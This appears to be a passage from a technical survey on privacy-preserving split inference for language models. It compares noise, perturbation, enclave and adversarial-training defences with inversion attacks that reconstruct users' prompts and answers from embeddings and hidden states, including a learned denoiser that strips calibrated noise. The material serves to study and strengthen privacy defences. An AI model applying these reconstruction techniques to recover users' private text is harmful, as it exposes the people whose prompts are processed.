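At η = 175, the noise disrupted BERT far more than the attack. The noise vectors had an average length of 4.4, more than twice the typical distance between two token embeddings. The attack still recovered 95% of tokens, because in 768 dimensions most of the noise points in directions that don't matter for telling two particular tokens apart. BERT had not been trained on such noisy vectors and performed only a little better than chance.

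A server could therefore get much better accuracy by running the nearest-neighbour attack on the vectors and giving BERT the result. This is post-processing, so it wouldn't change the formal guarantee. But it means the model works well at η = 175 largely because the server can read nearly all the words.

### Training the server's model on noisy input

Qu and colleagues adapted BERT by continuing its pre-training on public books and Wikipedia articles, to which they added noise as a client would. BERT's usual pre-training hides some tokens and has the model predict them from context. In the version that worked best overall, the model was trained to predict the original hidden tokens from noisy context.

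This raised accuracy on noisy vectors from 53% to 70% at η = 100 without changing the privacy guarantee. The adapted model also did better than BERT with nearest tokens, but only when the noise was strong. No setting in the table combined good accuracy with low recovery, since the simplest attack recovered at least 63% of tokens at every noise level that gave accuracy above 80%.

Adaptation can also weaken privacy without changing η. In pilot runs that let the embedding table change, training moved the embeddings so that noise was less likely to turn one token into another. This improved accuracy but made the tokens easier to recover, so Qu and colleagues froze the table. DPNR also trains its encoder with noise, but its scaling step prevents the encoder from reducing the noise's effect by making its vectors larger. CAPE (2021), covered in the section on adversarial training, adds a simulated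 attacker to training with noise.

The vendor has to agree to this retraining and may need a separate model for each noise level, since Qu and colleagues always trained and ran each model with the same level of noise. *Split-and-Denoise* instead has the client correct the result.

### Noise on the hidden states of chat models

Fan and Wang added Gaussian noise to hidden states after the fifth layer of several chat models, without retraining the server's part. They then attacked the noisy states with ActInv and had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 4.

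Random noise of this kind can ruin a model's answers before it hides the prompt. In Qwen3-0.6B, the attack's recall was still 87% at the second-highest noise level. At the highest level, recall fell to 3%, but the answers became useless, with an average grade of 0.54. Falcon3-1B's answers scored only 0.53 at the highest level, yet the attack still recovered 68% of the original tokens.

### Choosing changes that mislead the attacker

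One possible improvement is to alter the hidden states in directions that affect a reconstruction more than they affect the answer. Fan and Wang start from what happens when an attacker works backwards through a layer. Suppose the layer turns input z into output y, and the client changes the output by δ. If J is the matrix of the layer's derivatives at z, the attacker's reconstructed input is wrong by an amount Δ that satisfies approximately

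δ ≈ ΔJ

If the layer shrinks some direction to a tenth of its size, an error of 1 in the output along that direction becomes an error of 10 in the reconstructed input. Fan and Wang's Perturbation Amplification Factor (PAF) averages this effect over random changes δ:

PAF = E Σᵢ | ‖J‖ cos θᵢ / √(σᵢ + 1) |

Here σᵢ are the eigenvalues of JJᵀ, and θᵢ is the angle between the i-th eigenvector and the change carried back through J. A higher PAF should mean the layer is harder to reverse.

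In Falcon3-1B, PAF ranged from 0.116 to 5.281 across layers. Activation functions, the steps that make a network non-linear, had low PAFs in all four models tested, but removing them made the model produce only meaningless characters. Choosing the direction of the change helped more. In one part of Qwen3-0.6B's attention layer, PAF was 2.434 for the most damaging direction and about 0.9 for random noise.

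The evidence for PAF as a measure of privacy is unclear. Fan and Wang removed layers one at a time and repeated the attack, expecting it to improve most when they removed a high-PAF layer. A layer's PAF would then correlate positively with the attack's score after that layer was removed, but they report correlations between −0.59 and −0.81.

Their defence, PriPert, looks for the change that causes the largest reconstruction error within a fixed budget:

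maximise ‖Δ‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ μ

The default version uses the client's gradients to score each number in the hidden states, keeps the highest-scoring numbers and sets the rest to zero. It adds no noise. The table compares it with adding Gaussian noise and with zeroing the smallest numbers, on general questions with Qwen3-0.6B.

| Defence | Attack precision | Attack recall | Answer grade (0 to 4) |
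|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, lowest level | 99.8% | 98.5% | 3.16 |
| Gaussian noise, second-highest level | 94.5% | 86.8% | 2.64 |
| Gaussian noise, highest level | 3.6% | 2.9% | 0.54 |
| Zero the smallest 50% | 92.9% | 85.5% | 2.36 |
| Zero the smallest 90% | 27.8% | 22.6% | 1.62 |
| PriPert, zero 50% | 37.3% | 30.7% | 2.92 |
| PriPert, zero 70% | 18.0% | 14.5% | 2.63 |
| PriPert, zero 90% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 2.34 |

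At an answer grade of about 2.6, PriPert reduced the attack's recall to 14.5%, compared with 86.8% for Gaussian noise. But the grade is an average of scores that can differ widely. With half the numbers set to zero, PriPert's answers scored 3.82 for style and only 1.48 for completeness, so Maria Keller might get a well-written answer that leaves out the bleeding risk. On medical questions at the same setting, its answers scored 1.48 for accuracy and 0.85 for completeness, and the attack still recovered 36% of tokens.

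PriPert took 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on an RTX 4090, about four times as long as adding Gaussian noise. Protecting only the most important tokens reduced the time to about 1.2 seconds. A phone would presumably take much longer.

Fan and Wang prove that the reconstruction error is at least μ/C, where C measures how strongly the client's layers respond to changes. The bound holds for an attacker who finds an input that exactly reproduces the altered states. It doesn't cover an attacker who knows how PriPert works, runs candidate prompts through the same procedure and compares the results.

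They argue that ActInv already adapts to PriPert because it uses cosine distance, which they call insensitive to zeros. This is only partly true. The zeros drop out of the dot product, but the attacker's candidate still has non-zero values in those positions, which increase its length and so its distance from the target. An attack that compared only the positions PriPert did not set to zero could therefore work better. PriPert has no ε to limit what such an attack might recover.

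### Looking for directions the model ignores

*OSNIP* replaces each token embedding with a very different vector that should produce almost the same answer. The argument that such vectors exist is based on the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, where almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to any given vector. With 4,096 dimensions, fewer than one direction in 100 million has a cosine similarity with that vector above 0.1 or below −0.1. So if even a small share of directions preserves the model's output, some of them must be nearly perpendicular to the original embedding.

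A trusted third party trains a small network R to find these vectors. The network takes an embedding h and a user's secret key k and returns z = R(h, k), scaled to the same length as h. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

- **Utility:** D(f(h) ‖ f(z)), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions for the original and altered embeddings.
- **Privacy:** max(0, |cos(h, z)| − m), which penalises z if its angle to h is too far from 90 degrees. The margin m sets how far is too far.
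- **Diversity:** max(0, t − ‖R(h, k₁) − R(h, k₂)‖), which penalises the network if two keys give vectors less than t apart.

The third party needs gradients from the server's model for this, so the vendor has to cooperate, but the model itself stays unchanged.

The network preserves accuracy much better than random noise does. Across ten benchmarks, Qwen3-32B averaged 74.8% with protection and 74.7% without it, while Llama 3.2 3B averaged 58.8% with protection and 59.7% without it. The network added about a millisecond per prompt on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. Even with ten guesses per token, the nearest-neighbour attack recovered no tokens from the two Qwen models, 2.1% from Llama 3.2 3B and 6.6% from the 1B version.

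But the privacy loss trains the network to defeat this particular attack. The position-by-position attack of Thomas and colleagues did better, recovering 13% to 50% of all tokens depending on the model and layer, and 5% to 18% after excluding common words such as "the".

Perpendicular vectors aren't necessarily private. Rotating every embedding by 90 degrees would defeat a nearest-neighbour search, but anyone who knew the rotation could undo it. OSNIP's protection therefore depends on the key. An attacker who had the network recovered every token with the correct key and none with a wrong one. The tests didn't include an attacker who trained on examples from many different keys, as a server could if it obtained the software. If the network treats each token separately and the user keeps the same key, repeated words would produce identical vectors.

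The server can also attack the hidden states in later layers, which it computes itself. In Llama 3.2 3B, the altered states started out very different from the originals but became similar to them in those layers, which is why the answers stayed accurate. OSNIP, like PriPert, gives good results against particular attacks but lacks a guarantee like the one calibrated random noise provides.

### How an attacker removes noise

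Random noise spreads evenly over all dimensions, but the representations of real text usually don't. An attacker can use this difference to remove much of the noise. The attacker runs public text through a copy of the encoder and computes the principal components, the perpendicular directions in which the representations vary most. The attacker then keeps only the part of a noisy vector that lies along the first K components.

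If the vector has H dimensions and the noise n has variance σ² in each, its expected squared length before and after this projection P is

E‖n‖² = Hσ² and E‖Pn‖² = Kσ²

Keeping K of H components leaves K/H of the noise energy. Keeping 100 of 768, for example, leaves 13% of the energy and reduces the typical length of the noise to 36% of what it was. The text's signal loses only the part that lay outside those 100 directions. Most of the signal remains if the encoder concentrates its information in them, but this varies between encoders and would need measuring.

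*Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence of such concentration. It reports an average local intrinsic dimension of about 48 in clean pooled embeddings, meaning that embeddings of similar texts vary along roughly 48 independent directions. Those directions may differ between kinds of text, so one fixed set of 100 might still miss part of the signal.

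Their own attack learns to remove the noise. It targets a service that adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 to every pooled embedding it returns. The attacker can submit any text but never sees a clean embedding. The attacker can still estimate σ to within about 1% by submitting the same text ten times.

Noise of this size seriously weakens vec2text. The target embedding and the embedding of the current guess are both noisy, so their difference has twice the noise variance of either one. In 768 dimensions, the noise in the difference has a length of about 0.39. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks and noise makes up more of the measured difference.

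The attack avoids this by training a denoiser g, a small network that turns a noisy embedding y into an estimate of the clean one. Without clean examples, the attacker can't measure the denoiser's error directly. But for Gaussian noise, a formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate gives the correct error on average from noisy vectors alone:

‖g(y) − y‖² + 2σ² · div g(y) − dσ²

Here d is the number of dimensions. The first term keeps the estimate close to the received vector. The second term penalises a denoiser that passes the noise through, because div g(y) measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input.

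The attack then proceeds in three further stages:

1. Train vec2text's inverter to produce text from denoised embeddings.
2. Train the denoiser and inverter together, so that the denoiser preserves the details that help recover words.
3. Train the corrector on denoised versions of both the target and the guess.

Wang and colleagues used up to 7 million texts for training and tested the attack on passages of at most 32 tokens. BLEU measures matching word sequences and, like F1, is scored out of 100 here. GTR and GTE are two open embedding models.

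| Attack | BLEU, GTR | F1, GTR | F1, GTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text on clean embeddings, for comparison | 62.5 | 86.6 | 76.2 |
| vec2text trained on clean embeddings | 13.5 | 50.1 | 32.2 |
| vec2text trained on noisy embeddings | 19.2 | 58.1 | 39.6 |
| With a separately trained denoiser | 36.2 | 72.1 | 58.5 |
| With denoiser and inverter trained together | 48.8 | 77.2 | 63.4 |

The full attack recovered 89% of the F1 possible without noise on GTR, and 83% on GTE. It also reached an F1 of 77 on GTR for medical exam questions, which were not in its training data. Doubling the noise to σ = 0.02, without retraining the attack, lowered F1 on the main test set only to 72. An evaluation with ordinary vec2text would have made this defence look much safer than it is.

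### Why this doesn't contradict differential privacy

Removing noise is post-processing, so it can't weaken a differential privacy guarantee. The attack succeeds because σ = 0.01 never provided a meaningful one. With Gaussian noise, the vector that the server receives changes the log-odds between two possible embeddings at distance D by an average of

D² / 2σ²

in favour of the true one. For two embeddings a distance of 1 apart, this is 5,000, so the odds typically change by a factor of about e^5000. The noise looks substantial only because it confuses an attack that wasn't designed for it. For embeddings of length 1, the classical formula with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ requires σ to be about 9.7, nearly 1,000 times as much noise. No denoiser could get around that guarantee, however much data it was trained on.

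The same limit applies to the server's own model, because its answer is also post-processing of the noisy input. Suppose the correct answer to a question about a painkiller is "yes" for half of the users who ask and "no" for the other half. At ε = 1, the model can then be right at most 73% of the time, the same limit as for guessing between two drugs, even if it was trained on noisy input. With Gaussian noise from the classical formula, the limit is about 54%.

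## Getting a usable answer back after perturbation

This limit applies to the server, which receives only the noisy input. The client has the original prompt and the exact noise it added, so it can correct a reply that would otherwise be useless. This correction does not weaken privacy as long as the result stays on the client.

If a model consisted only of matrix multiplications, the correction could be exact. For a weight matrix W, an input x and noise η,

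W(x + η) − Wη = Wx

so the client would only have to subtract Wη. But language models have non-linear steps between the multiplications, and after dozens of layers the noise is no longer a separate term that anyone can subtract. Most methods therefore use a small model on the client to estimate the correction, which raises the question of whether that small model could have done the task alone.

### Denoising the returned embedding

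*Split-and-Denoise* is designed for services that return embeddings:

1. The client looks up the token embeddings and adds noise calibrated for metric differential privacy.
2. The server runs the rest of the model and returns the distorted output embedding.
3. A denoising model on the client estimates what the output would have been without noise.
4. The client uses the estimate for its own task, such as classifying the text.

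The server's model stays unchanged, but the vendor trains the denoiser in advance. At the same privacy budget, the method improved performance by more than 10% on average over earlier methods.

Later tests were less favourable. *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* applied the method to judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, scored by AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). When there was enough noise to limit the nearest-neighbour attack to recovering 2% of tokens, the AUC was 0.598. With much less noise, the attack recovered 40% of tokens and the AUC was 0.585. If the server's reply had been useful, the AUC should have risen as the noise fell, so the denoiser was probably getting little from the server at either level.

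Li, Li and Yang (2026), in *HiddenEcho*, trace the problem to noise that grows as it passes through the layers. Their server returns hidden states from several layers, compressed to fewer dimensions, and the client trains its denoiser on the user's own task. The denoiser is a small transformer that starts from the clean embeddings, A₀. Its layer i mixes its previous output with the server's hidden state Hᵢ:

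Zᵢ = wᵢAᵢ₋₁ + (1 − wᵢ)Hᵢ

Aᵢ = Aᵢ₋₁ + Tᵢ(Zᵢ)

Tᵢ is a transformer layer, and wᵢ is a learned weight between 0 and 1. At η = 100, the correction reduced the average squared error in the last hidden layer from 14.69 to 8.31.

The table gives AUC on three classification tasks with Qwen2-1.5B. As before, a larger η means less noise.

| Task | η | Tokens recovered by nearest neighbour | No correction | Split-and-Denoise | HiddenEcho |
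|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 100 | 1.2% | 0.551 | 0.513 | 0.660 |
| Paraphrases | 6,000 | 13.3% | 0.599 | 0.533 | 0.668 |
| Financial sentiment | 100 | 1.2% | 0.596 | 0.558 | 0.857 |
| Financial sentiment | 6,000 | 11.4% | 0.617 | 0.630 | 0.866 |
| News topics | 100 | 2.7% | 0.648 | 0.627 | 0.732 |
| News topics | 6,000 | 18.0% | 0.803 | 0.637 | 0.951 |

On the first two tasks, raising η by a factor of 60 hardly changed HiddenEcho's results. Its denoiser reads the clean text and learns from the task's labels, so it may have done most of the classification itself. Training a client model of the same size without the server's hidden states would test this, but the main experiments don't include that comparison. The server clearly helped with news topics, where AUC rose from 0.732 to 0.951, but at that setting the simplest attack recovered 18% of the tokens.

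For news topics, returning every layer required 10.5 MiB per training batch. Selecting the most useful layers and compressing them further reduced this to 1.5 MiB. One round of training took 108 seconds, compared with 95 without correction and 393 for Split-and-Denoise.

Training exposes the client's data in another way, because the server needs gradients from the client's loss to update its own trainable parts. These gradients depend on the clean embeddings and the labels, so the privacy guarantee for the noisy embeddings doesn't cover them.

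### Letting the server compensate

DEL, the method that *Differentially Private and Communication Efficient Large Language Model Split Inference* proposes, needs no denoiser on the client:

1. The client looks up each token embedding, and a small encoder compresses it to 1/32 of its length. For Llama 3 8B, 4,096 numbers become 128.
2. The client limits each number v to between −c and c, then randomly rounds it to one of 2ⁿ evenly spaced levels between −A and A. A larger A gives more privacy. On average, the rounded value equals v.
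3. The server's decoder expands the result to 4,096 numbers per token.
4. The server places a soft prompt in front and generates the answer. A soft prompt is a series of vectors, here 100 of them, that the vendor has trained to help the model cope with distorted input.

With n = 1, the client sends A with probability (A + v)/2A and −A otherwise, which is a form of randomised response.

Sending Llama 3 8B's full embeddings for 1,024 tokens takes more than 16 MB, while DEL's compressed version would take about 64 KB at 4 bits per number.

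In DEL, the soft prompt accounts for most of the recovered utility. On Wikipedia text, it reduced perplexity from 2,739 to 16.8 at the middle privacy setting, and from 4,280 to 32.1 at a stricter one. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token at each step.

DEL measures privacy with μ instead of ε. Distinguishing two possible tokens is about as hard as distinguishing two normal distributions whose centres are μ standard deviations apart. At μ = 1 the distributions overlap heavily, but at the middle setting above, μ = 52, they have practically no overlap. With one bit per number, a value at its limit would keep its sign about 96% of the time. The worst-case guarantee is therefore almost meaningless, and the case for privacy depends on results from two attacks, nearest-neighbour matching and a BERT-based attack. An attacker who trained on DEL's outputs could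 well do better.

### Rebuilding the answer on the client

These methods all need a server that accepts vectors. With a text-only API, the client can send an altered prompt and repair the answer itself. Tong, Chen and colleagues, in *InferDPT*, do this in three steps:

1. The client replaces the words of the private document at random but leaves the instruction, such as "extend this text", unchanged.
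2. The remote model answers the altered prompt.
3. A small language model on the client receives the original document and the remote answer. It writes a new answer that fits the original, borrowing from the remote one where it can.

RanText selects the replacement words. It adds Laplace noise to a word's embedding and measures how far the embedding moved. Every word within that distance of the original becomes a candidate, so the number of candidates varies at random. The client then draws one with the exponential mechanism, which favours closer words.

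The stated ε is too low. The proof assumes that the two words it compares share one fixed list, but in use the list is centred on the true word, so a different word would have a different list. The stated ε also covers only one token, so a 50-token document at ε = 3 has a total ε of at least 150.

RanText also drops any token outside a list of 11,000, which removes many proper nouns. Maria Keller's surname and the name of her medicine might disappear from the prompt.

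The main tests used the first 50 tokens of an article as the prompt for a 100-token continuation. GPT-4 was the remote model, and Vicuna 7B, compressed to 3.89 GB, ran locally. MAUVE measures how closely generated text resembles human writing, and higher scores are better.

| Text | GPT-4, unprotected | Vicuna alone | InferDPT, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.671 | 0.197 | 0.587 |
| Wikipedia | 0.453 | 0.158 | 0.274 |
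| Scientific papers | 0.736 | 0.366 | 0.395 |

The remote answer helped a lot with news and very little with scientific papers. At ε = 1, InferDPT scored 0.359 on the papers, slightly below Vicuna alone.

For 100 tokens, the word replacement took 0.05 seconds, the remote call 2.8 and the local rewriting 3.6. The client therefore waits at least as long for its own model as for the server.

### Could the local model have done it alone?

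The DEL paper repeats the comparison with other models and measures coherence, the similarity in meaning between the generated text and the target text. The remote model in this table is Llama 3 8B. Without protection, it scored 0.773 on Wikipedia text. The attack rates are for nearest-neighbour matching.

| Local model | Alone | InferDPT, attack recovers 2% | InferDPT, attack recovers 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
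| DialoGPT | 0.520 | 0.515 | 0.519 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.695 | 0.665 | 0.658 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.772 | 0.742 | 0.735 |

In every row, the local model did slightly better without the remote answer. Reducing the noise didn't help. The developers say this is because the local model sees the original text and can ignore the reply.

Llama 2 could improve little here because it was already as coherent as the remote model. But the result was similar with a much stronger remote model, Qwen2.5-72B, which scored 0.803 unprotected, while InferDPT with OPT-1.3B still reached only about 0.65.

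Both sets of results may be right, because they measure different things. A remote draft could make a small model's prose more natural, and so raise its MAUVE score, without making it more accurate. To separate the two effects, a tester could give the local model a remote reply to an unrelated prompt and see whether quality falls.

A news story has many acceptable continuations, but Maria Keller's question about whether she can take ibuprofen has a right answer. If RanText turned it into a question about a different drug, the local model would have to detect that the reply didn't apply to her. A model that could do this reliably could probably answer her question itself.

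DEL can't fall back on a local model, so its scores depend on the server. Its coherence was 0.562 when the attack recovered 2% of tokens and 0.783 when it recovered 20%. The higher score slightly exceeds the unprotected model's, but the soft prompt was trained on text from the same source. With a soft prompt trained on general web text, the scores fell to 0.514 and 0.756. At strong privacy, DEL did worse than OPT-1.3B running alone.

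### Subtracting the noise inside an enclave

Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), in *SpliTEE*, avoid estimation by subtracting the noise after each multiplication, before any non-linear step. This takes place in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected area of the server's processor whose contents the operator can't read. Enclaves mostly run on ordinary processors, which are much slower than graphics cards at running language models. SpliTEE therefore divides the work:

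1. The user sends the prompt to the enclave over an encrypted connection.
2. For each large multiplication, the enclave adds fresh Gaussian noise η to the input x and passes x + η to an unprotected graphics card.
3. The card returns W(x + η).
4. The enclave subtracts Wη, which it computed in advance, and performs the non-linear steps itself.

The noise cancels except for rounding errors, which grow with the size of the noise. At ε = 1, 84% of 200-token answers from Llama 3.2 3B were identical to the ordinary model's, and at ε = 10 all of them were. One multiplication in each layer stays in the enclave because it would need so much noise that rounding errors would ruin the output.

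On average, SpliTEE took 8.4 times as long as an unprotected graphics card, compared with 14 times for running everything in the enclave. With Qwen3 4B, generating 800 tokens took up to 36 seconds, instead of almost 83 in the enclave alone. These times exclude preparing Wη, which the enclave has to do because doing this on the card would expose the noise. Each mask is used only once, so a busy service would have to keep preparing and storing new ones, at roughly 4 MB per token judging by the dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B.

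The ε in SpliTEE is the same kind of parameter as DEL's μ. It covers one token's vector in one outsourced operation, and such parameters combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. One pass through Llama 3.2 3B exposes at least 84 noisy vectors per token, so at ε = 1 the total for processing a 100-token prompt alone is about 92. Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that they don't count these repeated releases, because doing so would require an overwhelming amount of noise. They rely instead on the results of an attack to show that the prompt is safe.

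The attacker trains a language model to turn vectors from the first layer into text, using 1,800 prompts and the same noise as the real system. GPT-5.4 then repairs the wording. On 500 test prompts, the repaired text had a token F1 of 79% without noise and about 16% with noise at ε = 1. Two unrelated test prompts score almost 21% because they share common words, so the noisy reconstructions contained no meaningful trace of the originals.

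The attack still failed at ε = 1,000 but largely succeeded at 2,500. This suggests that real prompts differ far less than the worst case the noise was calibrated for, and that SpliTEE has a considerable margin of safety. But stronger attacks are possible. Even without noise, this one missed about a fifth of the text, whereas the position-by-position attacks recovered nearly everything. It also combined at most three inputs from the same layer, while a real operator would see noisy vectors from all 28 layers.

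The methods make very different demands on the two sides:

| Method | What the client runs | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Split-and-Denoise | Embedding step and denoiser | Accept noisy embeddings and train the denoiser |
| HiddenEcho | Embedding step, denoiser and classifier | Return hidden states and take part in training |
| DEL | Embedding step and small encoder | Train the encoder, decoder and soft prompt |
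| InferDPT | Word replacement and a language model of about 4 GB | Nothing beyond the usual text API |
| SpliTEE | Encrypted connection and a check that the enclave is genuine | Run the enclave and prepare the noise inside it |

### The reply as a second leak

An answer written from noisy input can't reveal more than the input did, but it may be much easier to read. An accurate answer in plain text is a warning sign, because the model must have recovered the important content of the original prompt.

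Tong and colleagues checked how much of the original document reappeared in GPT-4's replies. Without protection, the overlap in single words was 11.0%. RanText reduced it to 7.8% at ε = 2 and 10.1% at ε = 14. The differences are so small that this measure is little help in judging whether a reply reveals a particular fact.

A three-part split is meant to hide the answer by running the last layers on the client. Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, show that this isn't enough. In their setting, the client has privately fine-tuned its layers, but the server still has the original versions. The attack has three stages:

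1. The server feeds the hidden states that leave its own layers into the original last layers. Fine-tuning usually changes these layers only slightly, so they produce a rough copy of the answer.
2. A small model, trained on 50 example texts, makes a rough guess at the prompt from the hidden states that the client sends.
3. The server refines both guesses by adjusting their embeddings until the original first layers reproduce the received hidden states. It works through the text in blocks of 50 tokens, which keeps the search accurate on long texts.

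The last stage can improve the answer as well as the prompt because a language model takes its own output as input. Each new token goes back through the client's first layers, so the server both helps generate the answer and receives it as input.

Across three models and three sets of questions, the average BLEU score for prompts and answers was between 0.80 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect copy. The table shows how several defences affected this score for Llama 3 8B on financial questions. Answer quality is the METEOR score, which measures similarity to a reference answer.

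| Defence | Answer quality | Attack score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.527 | 0.883 |
| DP-Forward | 0.533 | 0.850 |
| CusText | 0.498 | 0.849 |
| SanText | 0.431 | 0.805 |
| DualGuard | 0.510 | 0.446 |
| ADMI | 0.515 | 0.014 |

The results for the noise and word-replacement methods depend heavily on their settings. These methods protect only the model's input, but the attack also works on its output.

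DualGuard and ADMI, which Gu and colleagues propose, both train the client's last layers to differ from the public version. ADMI also limits how much information about the prompt passes through the first layers. It requires extra computation and offers no formal guarantee. The attack starts from the public layers, so a tougher test would use an attacker who had trained on layers altered by ADMI.

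### Hiding a classification result

A classification service returns a label instead of text, and the label may be the secret. An online diagnosis tool that names a disease tells its operator the disease, however well the client disguised the symptoms. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Language Model Inference with Instance Obfuscation*, call the protection of this result decision privacy. With n possible labels, the server should see each one with a probability close to 1/n:

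|Pr[y′ = cᵢ] − 1/n| ≤ ε

Here y′ is the label the server sees, and cᵢ is any possible label. This ε is a difference in probability and is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.

Their method, Instance-Obfuscated Inference, mixes the private text with ordinary sentences called obfuscators:

1. The client chooses at least one obfuscator for each label, preferring sentences that the model classifies with high confidence.
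2. It joins each obfuscator b to the private text x and requests a classification of both the combined text and b alone. An input privacy method disguises every request, and the client shuffles them with requests for other texts.
3. The client compares each pair of results. The label whose probability rises most when x is added, averaged over the obfuscators, is the answer for x.

In one example, the model gives "yes" a 12% probability for an obfuscator alone and 35% for the obfuscator combined with the private text. The server sees two answers of "no", but the client can tell that the private text made "yes" more likely.

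With one obfuscator per label, a yes-or-no question takes up to four requests and a five-way classification up to ten. Weaknesses in the input protection can also expose the answer. A server that could match each combined text with its obfuscator could do the same subtraction, and one that could reconstruct the private text could classify it directly.

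## Training the encoder to remove private information

Adversarial representation learning is more selective than random noise, which affects everything in a representation, including the parts the server needs. Developers train the client's encoder so that its output still supports the task but a simulated attacker does badly at recovering private information from it. Because this training happens before anyone uses the system, the client only has to run the trained encoder and send the result, and the protection adds little or no delay for users.

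### The training objective

Training involves three networks. The encoder turns a text into a representation h. A task classifier predicts a label from h, for example whether a review is positive. A second classifier, the training adversary, predicts a private attribute from the same h, such as the writer's age group. Write Lₜ for the task classifier's error and Lₐ for the adversary's. Training looks for

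min (encoder, task classifier) max (adversary) [Lₜ − λLₐ]

Because Lₐ has a minus sign, adjusting the adversary to maximise the expression reduces the adversary's error, while adjusting the encoder to minimise the expression increases it. The weight λ sets how much increasing the adversary's error counts relative to performing the task.

A method called gradient reversal trains all three networks together:

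1. Run a batch of texts through the encoder and give h to both classifiers.
2. Adjust each classifier to reduce its own error.
3. Carry both error gradients back to h, and multiply the adversary's by −λ.
4. Adjust the encoder using the sum of the two.

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. If λ is too large, the encoder discards so much that the task fails.

Suppose an app classifies the drug combinations in users' questions as safe or unsafe, and its developers want to hide whether the user is over 65. They need example questions labelled with both the answer and the user's age group. Hiding the age group should reduce accuracy only slightly if most answers don't depend on it. Accuracy would fall much more if the encoder hid whether Maria Keller takes a blood thinner, because that fact makes ibuprofen unsafe for her.

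### First experiments on text

Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, used this objective to hide the age, gender and country of reviewers on the website Trustpilot. The task was to predict each review's rating from one to five, with λ set to 0.001. The last three columns give the adversary's accuracy on test reviews.

| Training | Rating F1 | Age | Gender | Country |
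|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the most common value | not given | 57.8% | 62.3% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary | 40.1 | 65.3% | 66.9% | 53.4% |
| Adversarial, all three attributes | 40.2 | 61.8% | 62.5% | 28.1% |

The encoder hid gender almost completely and country mostly, without doing worse on the task. In a second experiment, which labelled parts of speech, adversarial training raised accuracy, from 89.9% to 92.0% for writers under 35. Li and colleagues suspect that the training stopped the model from relying on quirks of particular writers.

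But they measured privacy with the same adversary they had trained the encoder to defeat. Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018) warned in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* that this could overestimate privacy, so they froze the finished encoder, trained a new attacker on its output and reported that attacker's results.

They compared three defences. Multidetasking uses an adversary that predicts listed attributes, much like the one Li and colleagues used. Adversarial generation uses an adversary trained to reconstruct the whole text character by character, so developers don't have to list what is private. Declustering is meant to push apart the representations of texts whose writers share attributes, and it uses no adversary.

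The results varied a lot. In one test on Trustpilot reviews, the input included two extra tokens stating the writer's age group and gender. For Danish reviews, the three defences reduced the attacker's average accuracy on these attributes from 71.9% to between 64.3% and 67.5%, where guessing would score 60.0%. They reduced accuracy on the task by at most 0.3 percentage points. For French reviews, declustering raised the attacker's accuracy from 58.9% to 77.1%. Without the extra tokens, the attacker was at most 5 points better than guessing even against an undefended encoder, and the defences made little difference.

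News articles were harder to protect. The model classified each article by topic, while the attacker tried to detect which of five frequently mentioned people appeared in it. On one collection, multidetasking lowered the attacker's F1 from 66.3 to 51.8, but topic accuracy fell from 76.5% to 62.0%. Coavoux and colleagues attribute the loss to a strong correlation between names and topics. Adversarial generation preserved topic accuracy but made the names easier to detect.

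### What a fresh attacker recovers

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, compared the training adversary with a new attacker. They trained encoders on tweets to predict either sentiment or whether the tweet mentioned another user. The attributes to hide were race (inferred from location and wording), gender and age. Each attribute had two equally common values, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

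| Task | Attribute | Fresh attacker, ordinary training | Fresh attacker, adversarial training | Change in task accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | −2.7 |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | +0.3 |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | −1.9 |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | −2.2 |

In all four cases, the training adversary scored close to 50%, which would normally suggest that the encoder had removed the attribute. For sentiment and race, it scored 49.0%, while a fresh attacker with the same architecture and training tweets scored 56.0%. On tweets not used to train the encoder, the attacker scored 59.7%. Adversarial training removed hardly any information about gender.

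Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary by making it larger, raising λ from 1 to as much as 5, and training against several adversaries at once. Each change helped somewhat, but none removed the attributes completely. With λ above 5, training became so unstable that the task classifier did no better than guessing. Restarting the adversary at intervals or giving it more layers did not help further.

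The gap arises because the adversary trains against an encoder that keeps changing. When the adversary starts to use a clue, the next update may change how the encoder represents that clue instead of removing it. The adversary may therefore fail because the information is gone, or only because it has not yet learned the new representation. The encoder stops changing after release, so an attacker can take as long as necessary to learn from its output.

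A classifier with high error can still reveal a private attribute. If it is always wrong about a yes-or-no attribute, an attacker can recover the correct answers by reversing its predictions. Even a newly trained attacker of the same design is a mild test, since a real attacker could use a larger network or more data.

Adversarial training may leave attributes exposed if it does not target them. When Li and colleagues trained only against country, the adversary's accuracy on gender fell only from 66.9% to 66.8%. Elazar and Goldberg also examined DeepMoji, a public encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. A classifier identified race from DeepMoji's output with 84.7% accuracy, about as well as a network trained specifically to identify race.

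### CAPE (2021): adding noise to adversarial training

Plant, Gkatzia and Giuffrida introduced Context-Aware Private Embeddings (CAPE) in 2021. According to *You Are What You Write* (2022), the method takes a pooled embedding from a language model, adds Laplace noise in the same way as DPNR, and trains with a gradient-reversal adversary.

Adversarial training and noise complement each other. Adversarial training can target a known sensitive attribute, such as age, with less damage to the rest of the representation than noise would cause. Noise also protects attributes that developers haven't listed, and it limits a new attacker as much as it limits the adversary used in training.

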